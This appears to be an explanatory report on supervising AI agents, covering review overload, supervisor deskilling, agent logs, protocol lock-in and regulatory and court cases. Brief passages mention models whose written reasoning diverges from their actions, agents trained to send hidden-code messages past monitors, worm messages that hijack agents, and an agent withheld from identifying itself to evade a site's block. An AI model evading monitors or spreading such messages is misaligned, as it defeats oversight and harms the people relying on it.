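*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI wrote about 90% of them.

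Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times the level of early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold rise to the use of AI. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

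| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with saturation, since the reviewers' capacity for written criticism seems to have stayed fixed while their workload grew. Silent approval doesn't prove that a reviewer failed to read the change, because a good change may need no comment.

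Despite all this, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Code quality may have held up, either because AI reviewers caught the mistakes that people no longer looked for or because the code contained fewer mistakes to begin with. Two more results support this reading. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. Reviewers also still checked AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month.

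The measures may instead have become less sensitive. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate stays high even if quality falls. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices that it is faulty. They would undo 1% of all changes if 2% were faulty and people noticed half of those, but also if 4% were faulty and people noticed only a quarter. Bug fixes per developer also grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests in general, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old or new code.

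He and his colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and to leave open the possibility of problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody at the company understands. To choose between the readings, experts would have to re-examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after, without knowing which period each change came from. The company also adopted the tools enthusiastically and set no limit on tool budgets, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less strain on their reviewers.

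Data from other software projects suggest that people are reviewing less of all code, not only code written by AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for all kinds of changes. Changes with traceable AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive a human review than others, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Part of the overall decline came from new projects with looser review habits. In the group with the least review, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, but only to about 40% in projects active throughout.

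Studies of open-source projects differ on how closely people review AI contributions. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes people made together with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, changes from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than human ones. The difference may come from who submitted the work. A developer who uses AI on their own project can merge the result alone, whereas a change that an agent submits is more likely to have a person waiting to judge it. Comment counts are also an unreliable measure of scrutiny, because a long discussion may result from careful review or from a confusing change.

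### Whether supervisors lose their skills

Supervisors must know enough to disagree with an agent, and they may lose that knowledge if they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

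The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations they did without it afterwards. The fall is probably too large to be chance, but the study had no comparison group, so differences between the patients, the season or some other change at the centres may have contributed.

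A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations: first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
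|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain in skill between the first phase and the last, but the trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 31% after the software was removed. Skill loss therefore remains plausible but unproven, even in the field where researchers have measured it most directly.

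It is unclear whether supervisors of agents face a larger risk. A doctor with highlighting software still carries out the examination and looks at the same images as before, while a claims handler who now approves an agent's payments may not work through a single claim from start to finish all year. Reid and colleagues suggest setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves, which would keep them in practice and produce examples to compare with the agents' decisions.

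### Records split across agents

People who review work afterwards depend on records, which are harder to use when several agents share a job because each agent's log contains only its own part of the reasoning. In the Sydney example, each log looks correct on its own, and neither has an entry for the departure airport because nobody named one. A reviewer would have to read both logs alongside the contractor's message to notice the gap.

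With two agents this takes a few minutes. But five agents can exchange messages in ten pairs, and 50 agents in 1,225. If the logs name only the type of agent, a reviewer can't tell which of ten identical copies bought the ticket. If the copies share an account, the records may not show whom each one was acting for. A log may also show that an agent opened a shared file without showing which agent wrote the false claim in it.

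The extra reading also takes reviewers' time. If consulting several logs turns a two-minute check into a ten-minute one, the company with 50 agents needs 100 reviewers instead of 20.

A complete log can still be misleading, because the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act doesn't always match the strategy they then follow. Reid and colleagues still consider this text one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. They also warn against training agents on the scores from a monitoring system, because this could reward messages that get past the monitor, including messages in a hidden code.

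Companies that supply models have a similar problem. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send. It therefore had to judge those agents one action at a time, and classed only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. That figure is reassuring about single actions but much less informative about sequences, since an agent can collect a customer's details in 20 harmless steps and send them to the wrong company in the next.

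### Whether required oversight can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that a law requiring human supervision can do harm if the supervision often fails. Legislators who worry about an unreliable system allow it on condition that a person oversees its decisions. People are poor at correcting such systems, so the faults remain, but the condition makes the system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency that chose the system and the company that built it to an official who had little chance of catching them.

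In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the economic researcher Johannes Walter also complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

The strength of Green's argument depends on what an agency would do without the oversight requirement. If it would otherwise have rejected the system, the promise of oversight has led it to adopt a faulty one. If it would have used the system anyway, a reviewer who catches one serious mistake in five is better than none, as long as the agency doesn't drop other safeguards because it has a reviewer. A reviewer with real authority also gives people someone to appeal to when a decision harms them.

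The premise that people are poor at correcting these systems also holds better in some settings than in others. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people improved the result when they were better at the task than the AI, so a rule that assigns skilled people to work they understand could do real good. Green's argument is strongest for agents that handle large volumes of work, because even a skilled reviewer can do little in 12 seconds.

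Green would still let governments keep people in the process, but before adopting a system, an agency would have to show that the system suits the task and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The agency would then open that evidence to public scrutiny. For agents, part of the evidence could come from hiding known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload.

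## Economic theory: how users become tied to a platform or protocol

If an agency's reviewers miss too many planted errors, the agency has good reason to replace its AI agents, or at least the software people use to supervise them. But switching may cost too much, a situation economists call *lock-in*.

Lock-in can happen at two levels. A single company can depend on one of several incompatible platforms, like someone whose friends all use the same messaging app. A whole industry can also depend on a common protocol that turns out to be poor or insecure. Measures against one kind of lock-in can worsen the other. A common protocol makes it easier to leave a platform, but each company that adopts it makes the protocol harder to replace.

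### What a company would have to replace

*Switching costs* are everything a customer has to spend or give up to change suppliers. Suppose the company in the Sydney example wants to move its travel agents to another platform. The old platform may hold two years of *stored memory*, such as which hotels the staff complained about, in a form that other platforms can't read. Someone has to give the new agents *permissions* for the calendar, the company card and the airline accounts, and withdraw the old agents' access. Engineers have to rebuild the *custom connections* to the expenses system.

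*Staff habits* have to change too. Employees have learned to phrase requests so that the old agent gets them right, and the travel manager knows which of its mistakes to look for. A new agent will make different mistakes, so her reviews will probably be less effective for a while.

A common protocol removes only some of these costs. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most, including MCP and A2A, do little to establish shared meaning. Companies fill the gap with their own instructions and custom code, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a hidden cost. A company moving between two platforms that support the same protocol would still have to rewrite and retest those instructions and code.

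### How an early lead can become permanent

A product has *network effects* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when an agent on a popular platform can reach more business partners. It is indirect when a popular platform attracts developers, whose tools then attract more users.

The standard theory of how this leads to lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody has decided which side of the road to use. At first drivers choose either side. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, because driving against the majority is dangerous. The winning side need not be the better one, and offering a few drivers a small reward to switch would achieve nothing.

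Arthur then models two technologies that compete for users. Half the users prefer one and half the other, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each user's favourite is worth 10 points more to them at the start, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. As long as neither technology leads by more than 10 users, everyone chooses their favourite, and the lead drifts up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Once the lead reaches 11, every later user chooses the leader, even if their favourite is the other technology. With these numbers, the lead takes an average of 121 choices to reach 11.

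The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all users have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains one point with each adoption, while B starts at 8 but gains two. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second user, and nobody ever tries B. The eleventh user gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if the first ten had chosen it.

Arthur assumes that the technologies are open to all and that users choose once, without trying to predict what others will do. The assumption of openness suits open protocols better than commercial platforms, whose owners can buy an early lead with discounts. A later version of the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), finds that lock-in can get worse when users form rational expectations about other people's choices. A company that expects one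 protocol to win has a reason to adopt it early, whatever its quality.

### Why nobody wants to move first

Real companies can switch protocols later, so what they would gain by switching matters. Suppose 31 firms all deal with one another through an old protocol, and each firm gains one unit of benefit for every partner it can reach. A safer protocol is worth an extra 10 units to each firm that uses it, but firms on different protocols can't reach each other.

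| Partners that have already moved | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | 19 | 21 |
| 30 | 0 | 40 |

A firm that moves alone loses 20, but if all the firms move together, each gains 10. A firm deciding by itself gains from moving only if more than 10 of its partners have already moved.

A small subsidy fails here, as it does on the island. If a government offered every firm 5 to switch, the first to move would still lose 15. Getting 11 firms to move at once could work, because the other 20 would then follow without any subsidy. Until they did, the first 11 would each be 10 worse off than before, so a government or a very large customer would have to compensate them or require them to move.

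An account of path dependence published on FindLaw, a legal information site, uses a stricter test for lock-in, counting only cases in which a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching is not expensive. The example shows why the last condition matters. If each firm also had to spend 15 on the move itself, moving together would leave it 5 worse off, and it would be right to stay. If the move cost 4, each firm would gain 6 from a joint move, but a firm would now benefit from following only after more than 12 partners had moved.

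By this test, high switching costs alone don't show that anything has gone wrong. The test is less convincing when the supplier created those costs, for example by refusing to export an agent's memory, because the supplier could often remove the obstacle with little effort.

### Translators between platforms

Companies can sometimes avoid choosing between platforms by translating between them. Connecting every pair of six incompatible platforms takes 15 two-way translators, but only six if each platform translates to and from one common standard. With ten platforms, a common standard reduces the number of translators from 45 to 10.

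Maintenance widens the gap between pairwise translators and a common standard. If each of the six platforms changes its format twice a year, every change affects five pairwise translators, so engineers make 60 repairs a year. With a common standard they make 12, though a change to the standard itself would affect all six platforms.

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, looked at eight protocols and formats for agents and found that none worked with the others. They doubt that translators between protocols are a lasting solution, partly because translators need repairs and partly because attackers have exploited similar bridges between blockchains. A translator for agents would also be an attractive target, since anyone who controlled it could alter the messages passing through it.

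Sharma and colleagues propose a small set of shared conventions based on existing web technology. Agents exchange messages over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, keep track of a conversation as websites do, and publish a description of themselves at a predictable address. Adding these conventions to A2A and two other protocols took about 200 lines of code each and let agents on different protocols work together. The additions delayed a request by a few thousandths of a second, while the model took more than three seconds to write its answer.

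This is good evidence that incompatible message formats are easy to connect when the developers want to. It is weaker evidence that agents will interpret messages the same way, because the conventions let agents describe their requirements in free text, which can be misunderstood as in any other free-text handoff. A prototype also doesn't show whether competing companies would cooperate. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that a dominant company can benefit from incompatibility because it keeps competitors out. They compare an agent's reputation record to a restaurant's Yelp profile, which the restaurant can't transfer to Google.

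Fragmentation is not inevitable either. One of the eight, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, has since merged into A2A. Each merger reduces the number of translators needed but makes any weakness in the surviving protocol matter more.

### An insecure protocol that everyone uses

Chan and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to exchange routing information. Each network announces which others it can reach, but BGP provides no way to verify these announcements, so any network can announce a route to any other. In 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube within the country, accidentally sent its routing information abroad, and brought YouTube down worldwide.

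A verifiable version of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Chan and colleagues describe obstacles that match those the 31 firms faced. A network that abandons a common protocol can lose traffic, and it may benefit from a replacement only once enough others have adopted it.

Companies could become tied to a flawed agent protocol, such as one that lets an agent claim to represent a company but gives the recipient no way to check. One accidental claim could then misdirect orders or payments at many companies at once. All of them would know about the weakness, but none would have a reason to leave first.

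However, insecure protocols don't always persist. Browsers warn users about websites without HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, so each site has a reason to adopt it whatever other sites do. Chan and colleagues suggest a comparable certificate system for agents, with warnings against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards. In the example, such warnings would be a reason to leave the old protocol even before any partner had moved. Market concentration might help, since a handful of developers could introduce the warnings for most agents in use.

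### From lock-in to harm

Depending on a supplier does little harm while its product works well, but when the product develops a fault, lock-in keeps customers exposed to it. Suppose an update makes a platform's agents approve duplicate invoices, which costs a company $10,000 a month. If moving to another platform costs $300,000, it would take 30 months of losses to justify the move, compared with two months if moving costs $20,000. A supplier is under much less pressure to fix the fault if all its customers face the higher switching cost.

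*Supervision can stop where another platform takes over.* When an agent passes a job to an agent on another platform, the travel manager may see only the request and the answer, and none of the work in between. Chan and colleagues warn that one company's identity system may fail to recognise identities issued by a competitor. The two platforms' records might then disagree about which agent did the work, and a reviewer could not match them up.

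Suppliers may also have reasons to leave out useful controls. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies could hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the companies money, such as making purchases or viewing ads. Customers can respond by switching to a supplier with better controls, unless they are locked in, in which case they can only complain.

When a company depends on one supplier, an outage, a suspended account or the supplier's bankruptcy also stops all the company's agents at once. A second supplier helps only if its agents already have the necessary permissions and information, and if it doesn't rent the same underlying model. Staff could do the work by hand in the meantime if enough of them still know how.

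### Whether agents can undo lock-in

AI agents may weaken lock-in. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents make it cheap to connect services and nearly impossible for a platform to prevent it. An agent can write code that translates between two formats, and others can then reuse that code. If a platform has no interface for software, an agent can click through its website as a person would. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best success rate rose from 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

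Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to payroll, accounting and other systems that companies rarely replace because switching is laborious. They expect agents to transfer the data, test the new connections, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. The cost of that labour would fall towards zero. This prediction comes from an economic model rather than from measurement, but agents do these kinds of tasks well because a program can check whether each record arrived.

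Cheap translation could solve the problem of moving first. If a firm that switches to the safer protocol can still reach all 30 partners through a translator, it gets a benefit of 40 immediately and has no reason to wait for others to switch. The firm gains from switching as long as the translator reaches more than 20 partners.

The strongest reply is that much of customer lock-in has causes other than engineering. *Access* depends on permission. Many services forbid automated use in their terms, and Marro and Torr acknowledge that platforms are already defending themselves. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of meaningless decoy pages. A firm can't safely build its business on a translator that the platform may block.

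Identity is a related obstacle. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to respond by demanding proof that a human is present. Whether an agent can log in for its owner would then depend on the law. If the law treats the agent as the user, people can easily switch platforms, but if it treats the agent as automated traffic, the platform can refuse it.

Data rights limit what an agent can move to a new platform. It can copy the records that the old platform shows its owner, but not the history that the platform withholds and uses to improve its service. Regulation also ties users to a platform. A new payroll provider can import every salary overnight, but the employer also needs someone to take responsibility for tax filings and correct mistakes from previous years.

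The argument is therefore most convincing for custom connections and routine data transfers, and much less convincing for memory and permissions that the old platform controls. It is also weak when the common protocol is insecure, because a translator can convert a message from the old protocol into the new one's format but can't add proof of who sent it if the original contained none. The firm that reaches its 30 partners through a translator gets only part of the 10 points it hoped to gain from better security.

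Marro and Torr concede that companies may also become locked in to whoever supplies the agents that do the translating. Those agents would hold a company's memory and permissions for every service it uses, so replacing them could be harder than replacing any one service. Marro and Torr recommend open-source agents and adapters for several protocols, but these are likely to help only companies that insist on them before choosing a supplier.

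### When to set a standard

The easiest time to replace a poor protocol is before many companies use it. In the example, a firm with nine partners on the old protocol would gain by moving alone, since it would give up 9 to get 10, but a firm with eleven would lose. However, a protocol with so few users has usually had too few incidents to reveal its flaws. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. People can easily change a technology while they know little about its effects, but it has become difficult to change by the time they understand them.

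Earlier standards for agents show the risk of standardizing too much too soon. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers developed languages called KQML and FIPA-ACL that let agents exchange requests and commitments with precisely defined meanings. Yuan and colleagues explain that these languages depended on vocabularies that experts had to write by hand, and that they were often too rigid for open-ended use. Their designers could hardly have planned for today's agents, which can read ordinary language.

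Messaging apps show the risk of waiting too long to set a standard. Sharma and colleagues describe how the large services each built their own formats and identity systems, and remain largely incompatible. Once they had done so, each service had users to lose by opening up. Sharma and colleagues therefore reject the view that competition alone will produce good standards. They want a minimal standard now that developers can extend later, as developers did with the early web.

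This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves open what the minimum should include. A minimal standard is likely to produce omissions like BGP's lack of verification, which has proved hard to correct. It may be wiser to leave out features that developers can add individually, such as new types of content, and to include from the start those that work only if everyone has them, such as proof of identity.

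Chan and colleagues stress that common infrastructure needs update procedures. One option would be to give each version of a protocol an expiry date. All 31 firms would then switch on the same day and gain 10 each, whereas a firm that switched first would lose 20. A marketplace operator could enforce the date by disconnecting any firm that missed it. In an open environment with no common authority, firms would have to trust one another to keep to it.

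### Connections also carry errors

Even a well-designed standard lets errors and attacks spread further. Chan and colleagues warn that spammers could broadcast messages to agents, scammers could use an address system to pick their targets, and worms could spread from agent to agent. A worm here is a message that hijacks the agent that reads it and makes that agent pass it on.

If three agents read each output and each agent accepts 30% of wrong outputs, an average of 0.9 readers accept each wrong output. A fourth such reader raises this average, called the reproduction number, to 1.2, and errors can keep spreading when it is above 1. A common protocol could add that fourth reader on another platform, and errors could then reach agents on all six platforms instead of one. If the outside reader verifies claims from other platforms and accepts only 5% of wrong ones, the reproduction number stays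 below 1, at 0.95.

Incompatibility between platforms helps contain harmful messages between agents, but it also blocks useful ones. Chan and colleagues note that agents could use a shared channel to warn others about a security flaw, and that the channel's administrators could withdraw messages sent by a worm. With a common identity system, a company that caught a malicious agent on one platform could also block it on others.

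Companies can avoid part of the trade-off by separating the ability to leave a platform from the ability to connect to others. A platform that lets customers export their agents' memory, instructions and records in a common format reduces switching costs without opening a live connection to another platform. Exporting doesn't help a company reach partners on other platforms, but it may be all the interoperability the company needs for agents that work only internally.

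Standards for message formats are further along than standards for proving an agent's identity and authority. As a result, companies can connect their agents to strangers' agents before they can reliably identify those agents, limit what they may do, or block them.

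## Market inquiries and court cases on access and switching

To show that AI agents have already locked users in, researchers would have to find people or companies who stay with an inferior agent because switching would take too much money or effort. Competition authorities and courts have mostly produced evidence on related questions, such as how large the leading suppliers are, what makes switching hard, and whether a platform is allowed to block other companies' agents.

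### How the French authority investigated

The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition regulator, opened an inquiry into AI agents on its own initiative in January 2026. It published the resulting opinion as *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). About 40 organisations answered its public consultation, and it held hearings with Google, OpenAI, and companies in retail, travel and media. It also consulted competition authorities abroad, including the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which had published a report on agentic AI and consumers in March 2026.

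The respondents know the industry well, but many have an interest in the outcome. A supplier with many users benefits if the regulator believes switching is easy, and a smaller rival benefits if the regulator believes it is hard. The Autorité quotes respondents without naming them, so readers often can't tell which kind of company made a claim.

The authority also ran its own test, putting shopping questions to two agents, one based on OpenAI's technology and one on Google's Gemini, and recording the websites they used as sources. The test used 550 questions, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. OpenAI's agent cited 152 different domains and the Gemini agent cited 276. The Gemini agent relied heavily on price comparison sites, and one of them, Idealo, appeared in 87% of its answers.

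The test is relevant to how much shops may come to depend on agents. Someone who uses a search engine typically gets a first page of ten links, while an agent usually presents only a few products. A shop that is missing from the comparison site an agent uses most may therefore lose sales without knowing why. But the authority did not ask anyone to switch agents, so the test provides no evidence about whether users can switch.

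### What a share of 84% measures

The Autorité reports, using data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. This figure is not based on a market definition in the competition law sense, which requires working out which products customers would accept as substitutes. The opinion did not need that analysis because it does not decide whether any company has broken the law. The authority's English summary, *AI agents*, still calls the figure a share of "the market".

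EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* gives Sensor Tower's figures for the same month: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, which add up to 84.4%. These are general assistants that many people use only to ask questions, so the total is weak evidence about the agents an insurer builds into its claims handling. It may also understate dependence on a few suppliers, because some smaller companies' agents run on the large companies' models. Perplexity's agent, for example, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

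ChatGPT's share fell steadily from September 2025 and first dropped below half in March 2026. EMARKETER adds that consumers are switching between assistants. This is some evidence against lock-in, but a falling share doesn't prove that anyone has left. If ChatGPT has 60 of 100 users and 30 newcomers all choose a competitor, its share falls to about 46% even though it has kept every user. A stable share wouldn't prove lock-in either, since as many users may be arriving as leaving. Market shares show how many people lock-in could affect, but only records of individual users' choices over time could show whether they are free to move.

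### Why agents are hard to leave

Launching an agent is fairly easy. A new company can rent a model or download a freely available one, and Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Reaching users is harder, because Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has three billion users. This barrier isn't absolute, since OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without controlling such products.

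The Autorité finds no direct network effects for now, because one person doesn't immediately benefit when another uses ChatGPT. Arthur's model of competing technologies therefore fits assistants less well than it fits protocols. Indirect effects do exist, because a large user base provides data for improving the agent and attracts developers who connect their services to it. Direct effects could appear later if agents from the same supplier work together better than agents from different suppliers.

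Many people and companies already use several agents side by side, partly because the basic versions are free. This limits lock-in, but asking a second agent an occasional question is easier than moving all their work to it. The authority describes much the same switching costs for companies as theory predicts, and respondents also cited security approvals and multi-year contracts. Individuals who switch lose their past conversations and the project spaces that hold their standing instructions.

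Some suppliers have begun to reduce these losses. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for importing what another agent has learned about a user. Anthropic provides a request, which the user pastes into the old agent before copying the answer into Claude. Google soon offered something similar in France. The Autorité points out that the old supplier could instruct its agent to refuse the request. The tool also helps only people who are changing agents completely, because anyone using two agents in parallel would have to repeat the transfer whenever one of them learned something new.

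Connecting to other software is a further obstacle. An agent that a supplier builds into its own office programs often has fuller access to documents, calendars and messages than a competitor's agent connecting from outside. One respondent said that passing permissions from one system to another was still far from solved, and that frequent changes to MCP made connections harder to maintain.

Companies that sell agents can also depend on a supplier. If they rent a model, its developer controls its price, updates and availability. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A European company whose agent relied on one of those models would have had to replace it at short notice. The episode shows the risk of depending on one supplier, which is smaller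 for companies that already use several models. It is evidence of lock-in only if the model would have been hard to replace.

The authority concludes that using several agents tends to limit lock-in, but that poor portability and interoperability may still keep users from replacing one agent with another. This is a careful reading of the evidence, but the opinion does not estimate the cost of a typical switch or how many users have wanted to leave and given up. The barriers exist, but the opinion does not show whether they are high enough to keep people with an inferior agent.

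### Forecasts and recommendations

Much of the opinion concerns agents that complete purchases themselves, a service not yet available in France when the Autorité published the opinion. Less than 5% of the traffic to French shopping sites came directly from agents, but the Autorité reports that this could reach nearly 25% by 2030. It sees room for newcomers because no company has yet gained a dominant position in this kind of shopping, but warns that established companies could use their data and user bases to gain one quickly.

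Such a forecast is useful because it identifies how lock-in could arise and which measurements would reveal it. The warning will have been right if agents bring in a quarter of sales by 2030 and shops can't get their products into the agents' answers on reasonable terms. The forecast doesn't show that this is happening now, and the authority writes that it is "too early to establish definitive scenarios", but the Collingridge dilemma gives a regulator reason to warn early.

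Its six recommendations are correspondingly modest:

1. Governments should fully apply existing law and prefer guidance to new rules. Any new legislation should come from the EU.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent makers, users' ability to choose a rival agent, and the way agents rank services.
3. They should also watch the channels through which agents reach customers. The European Commission should consider bringing marketplaces for AI models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms.
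4. Public bodies should help users compare agents and should test agents themselves.
5. Companies should let other suppliers' agents connect to their services, and let users move to another agent without a significant loss of information or functions.
6. Companies should develop standards for shopping agents openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

The fifth recommendation would do most for a customer who wants to leave, but it is only an invitation to companies. A supplier that profits from its customers' switching costs has little reason to accept it.

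Two open-source protocols for buying through AI agents already compete. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google and its partners launched the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. To use Google's, a shop publishes a file listing what it offers and which payments it accepts. To use OpenAI's, it has to apply and regularly send in its catalogue. Anyone may copy the code of either protocol, but shops could still depend on the company that decides whom to admit.

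### Closing a platform to other agents

Regulators have also dealt with cases in which a platform excluded other companies' agents. In October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for WhatsApp's business service that shut out assistants competing with its own. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms. The Autorité reports that the European Commission followed in June 2026 with interim measures to restore free access while it investigates.

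The WhatsApp case is stronger evidence than a forecast because a company had changed its terms and two authorities had intervened. The evidence is still limited, because authorities adopt interim measures before they reach a final decision, and a WhatsApp user can open a competitor's app on the same phone. The excluded companies stood to lose an easy way to reach people who rarely look for another assistant.

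Amazon has blocked agents from several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. Its dispute with Perplexity led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether a company breaks anti-hacking law when its agent uses another company's website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying *user-agent string*, a line of text that shows a website which software is making a request. Amazon could have used the string to recognise and block the assistant.

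Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" of violations because Perplexity had continued to access Amazon's systems after a written demand to stop and had sent private user data to its own servers. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

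On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision and lifted the injunction. The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, so the judges had to decide who was accessing the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their description of how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's request and Perplexity's instructions.

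Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges concluded it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". On this reasoning, Comet's assistant is a tool the customer uses. Amazon's demand that Perplexity stay away then matters much less, because Perplexity can't have accessed the computers without permission if it didn't access them at all.

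The customer chose the task and has an account that Amazon lets them use, although they asked only for a product and Perplexity's servers decide where to click. One could object that the more of those decisions an agent makes, the less it resembles an ordinary tool. But if getting help with navigation made the helper an intruder, software that people use to read or fill in web pages might face the same accusation.

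The judges noted limits to their holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claims under the two anti-hacking laws, and they sent the case back to the lower court. Their reasoning also relied on how Comet works, so a court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's computers and shops while the customer is asleep. The decision also did not settle whether using an agent breaches Amazon's terms of service.

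The ruling matters for lock-in mainly because it weakens one legal tool that a platform could use against agent makers. It doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone's agent, and the judges did not have to decide whether Amazon's customers were locked in or whether its policy harmed competition.

### Amazon blocks Meta's Muse

On 20 September 2026, less than seven weeks after the ruling, Amazon used technical means to block another agent, Meta's Muse, from shopping on its site, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta had launched Muse on 8 September as a personal agent that can send emails, fill in forms and shop with a single-use payment card. Anyone who tried to shop on Amazon with Muse received a warning that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed".

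The wording matters after the Perplexity ruling because, if the customer is the one who gains access, the customer may also be the one who breaks the site's rules. A legal theory that protects the maker of an agent could therefore leave the agent's users more exposed.

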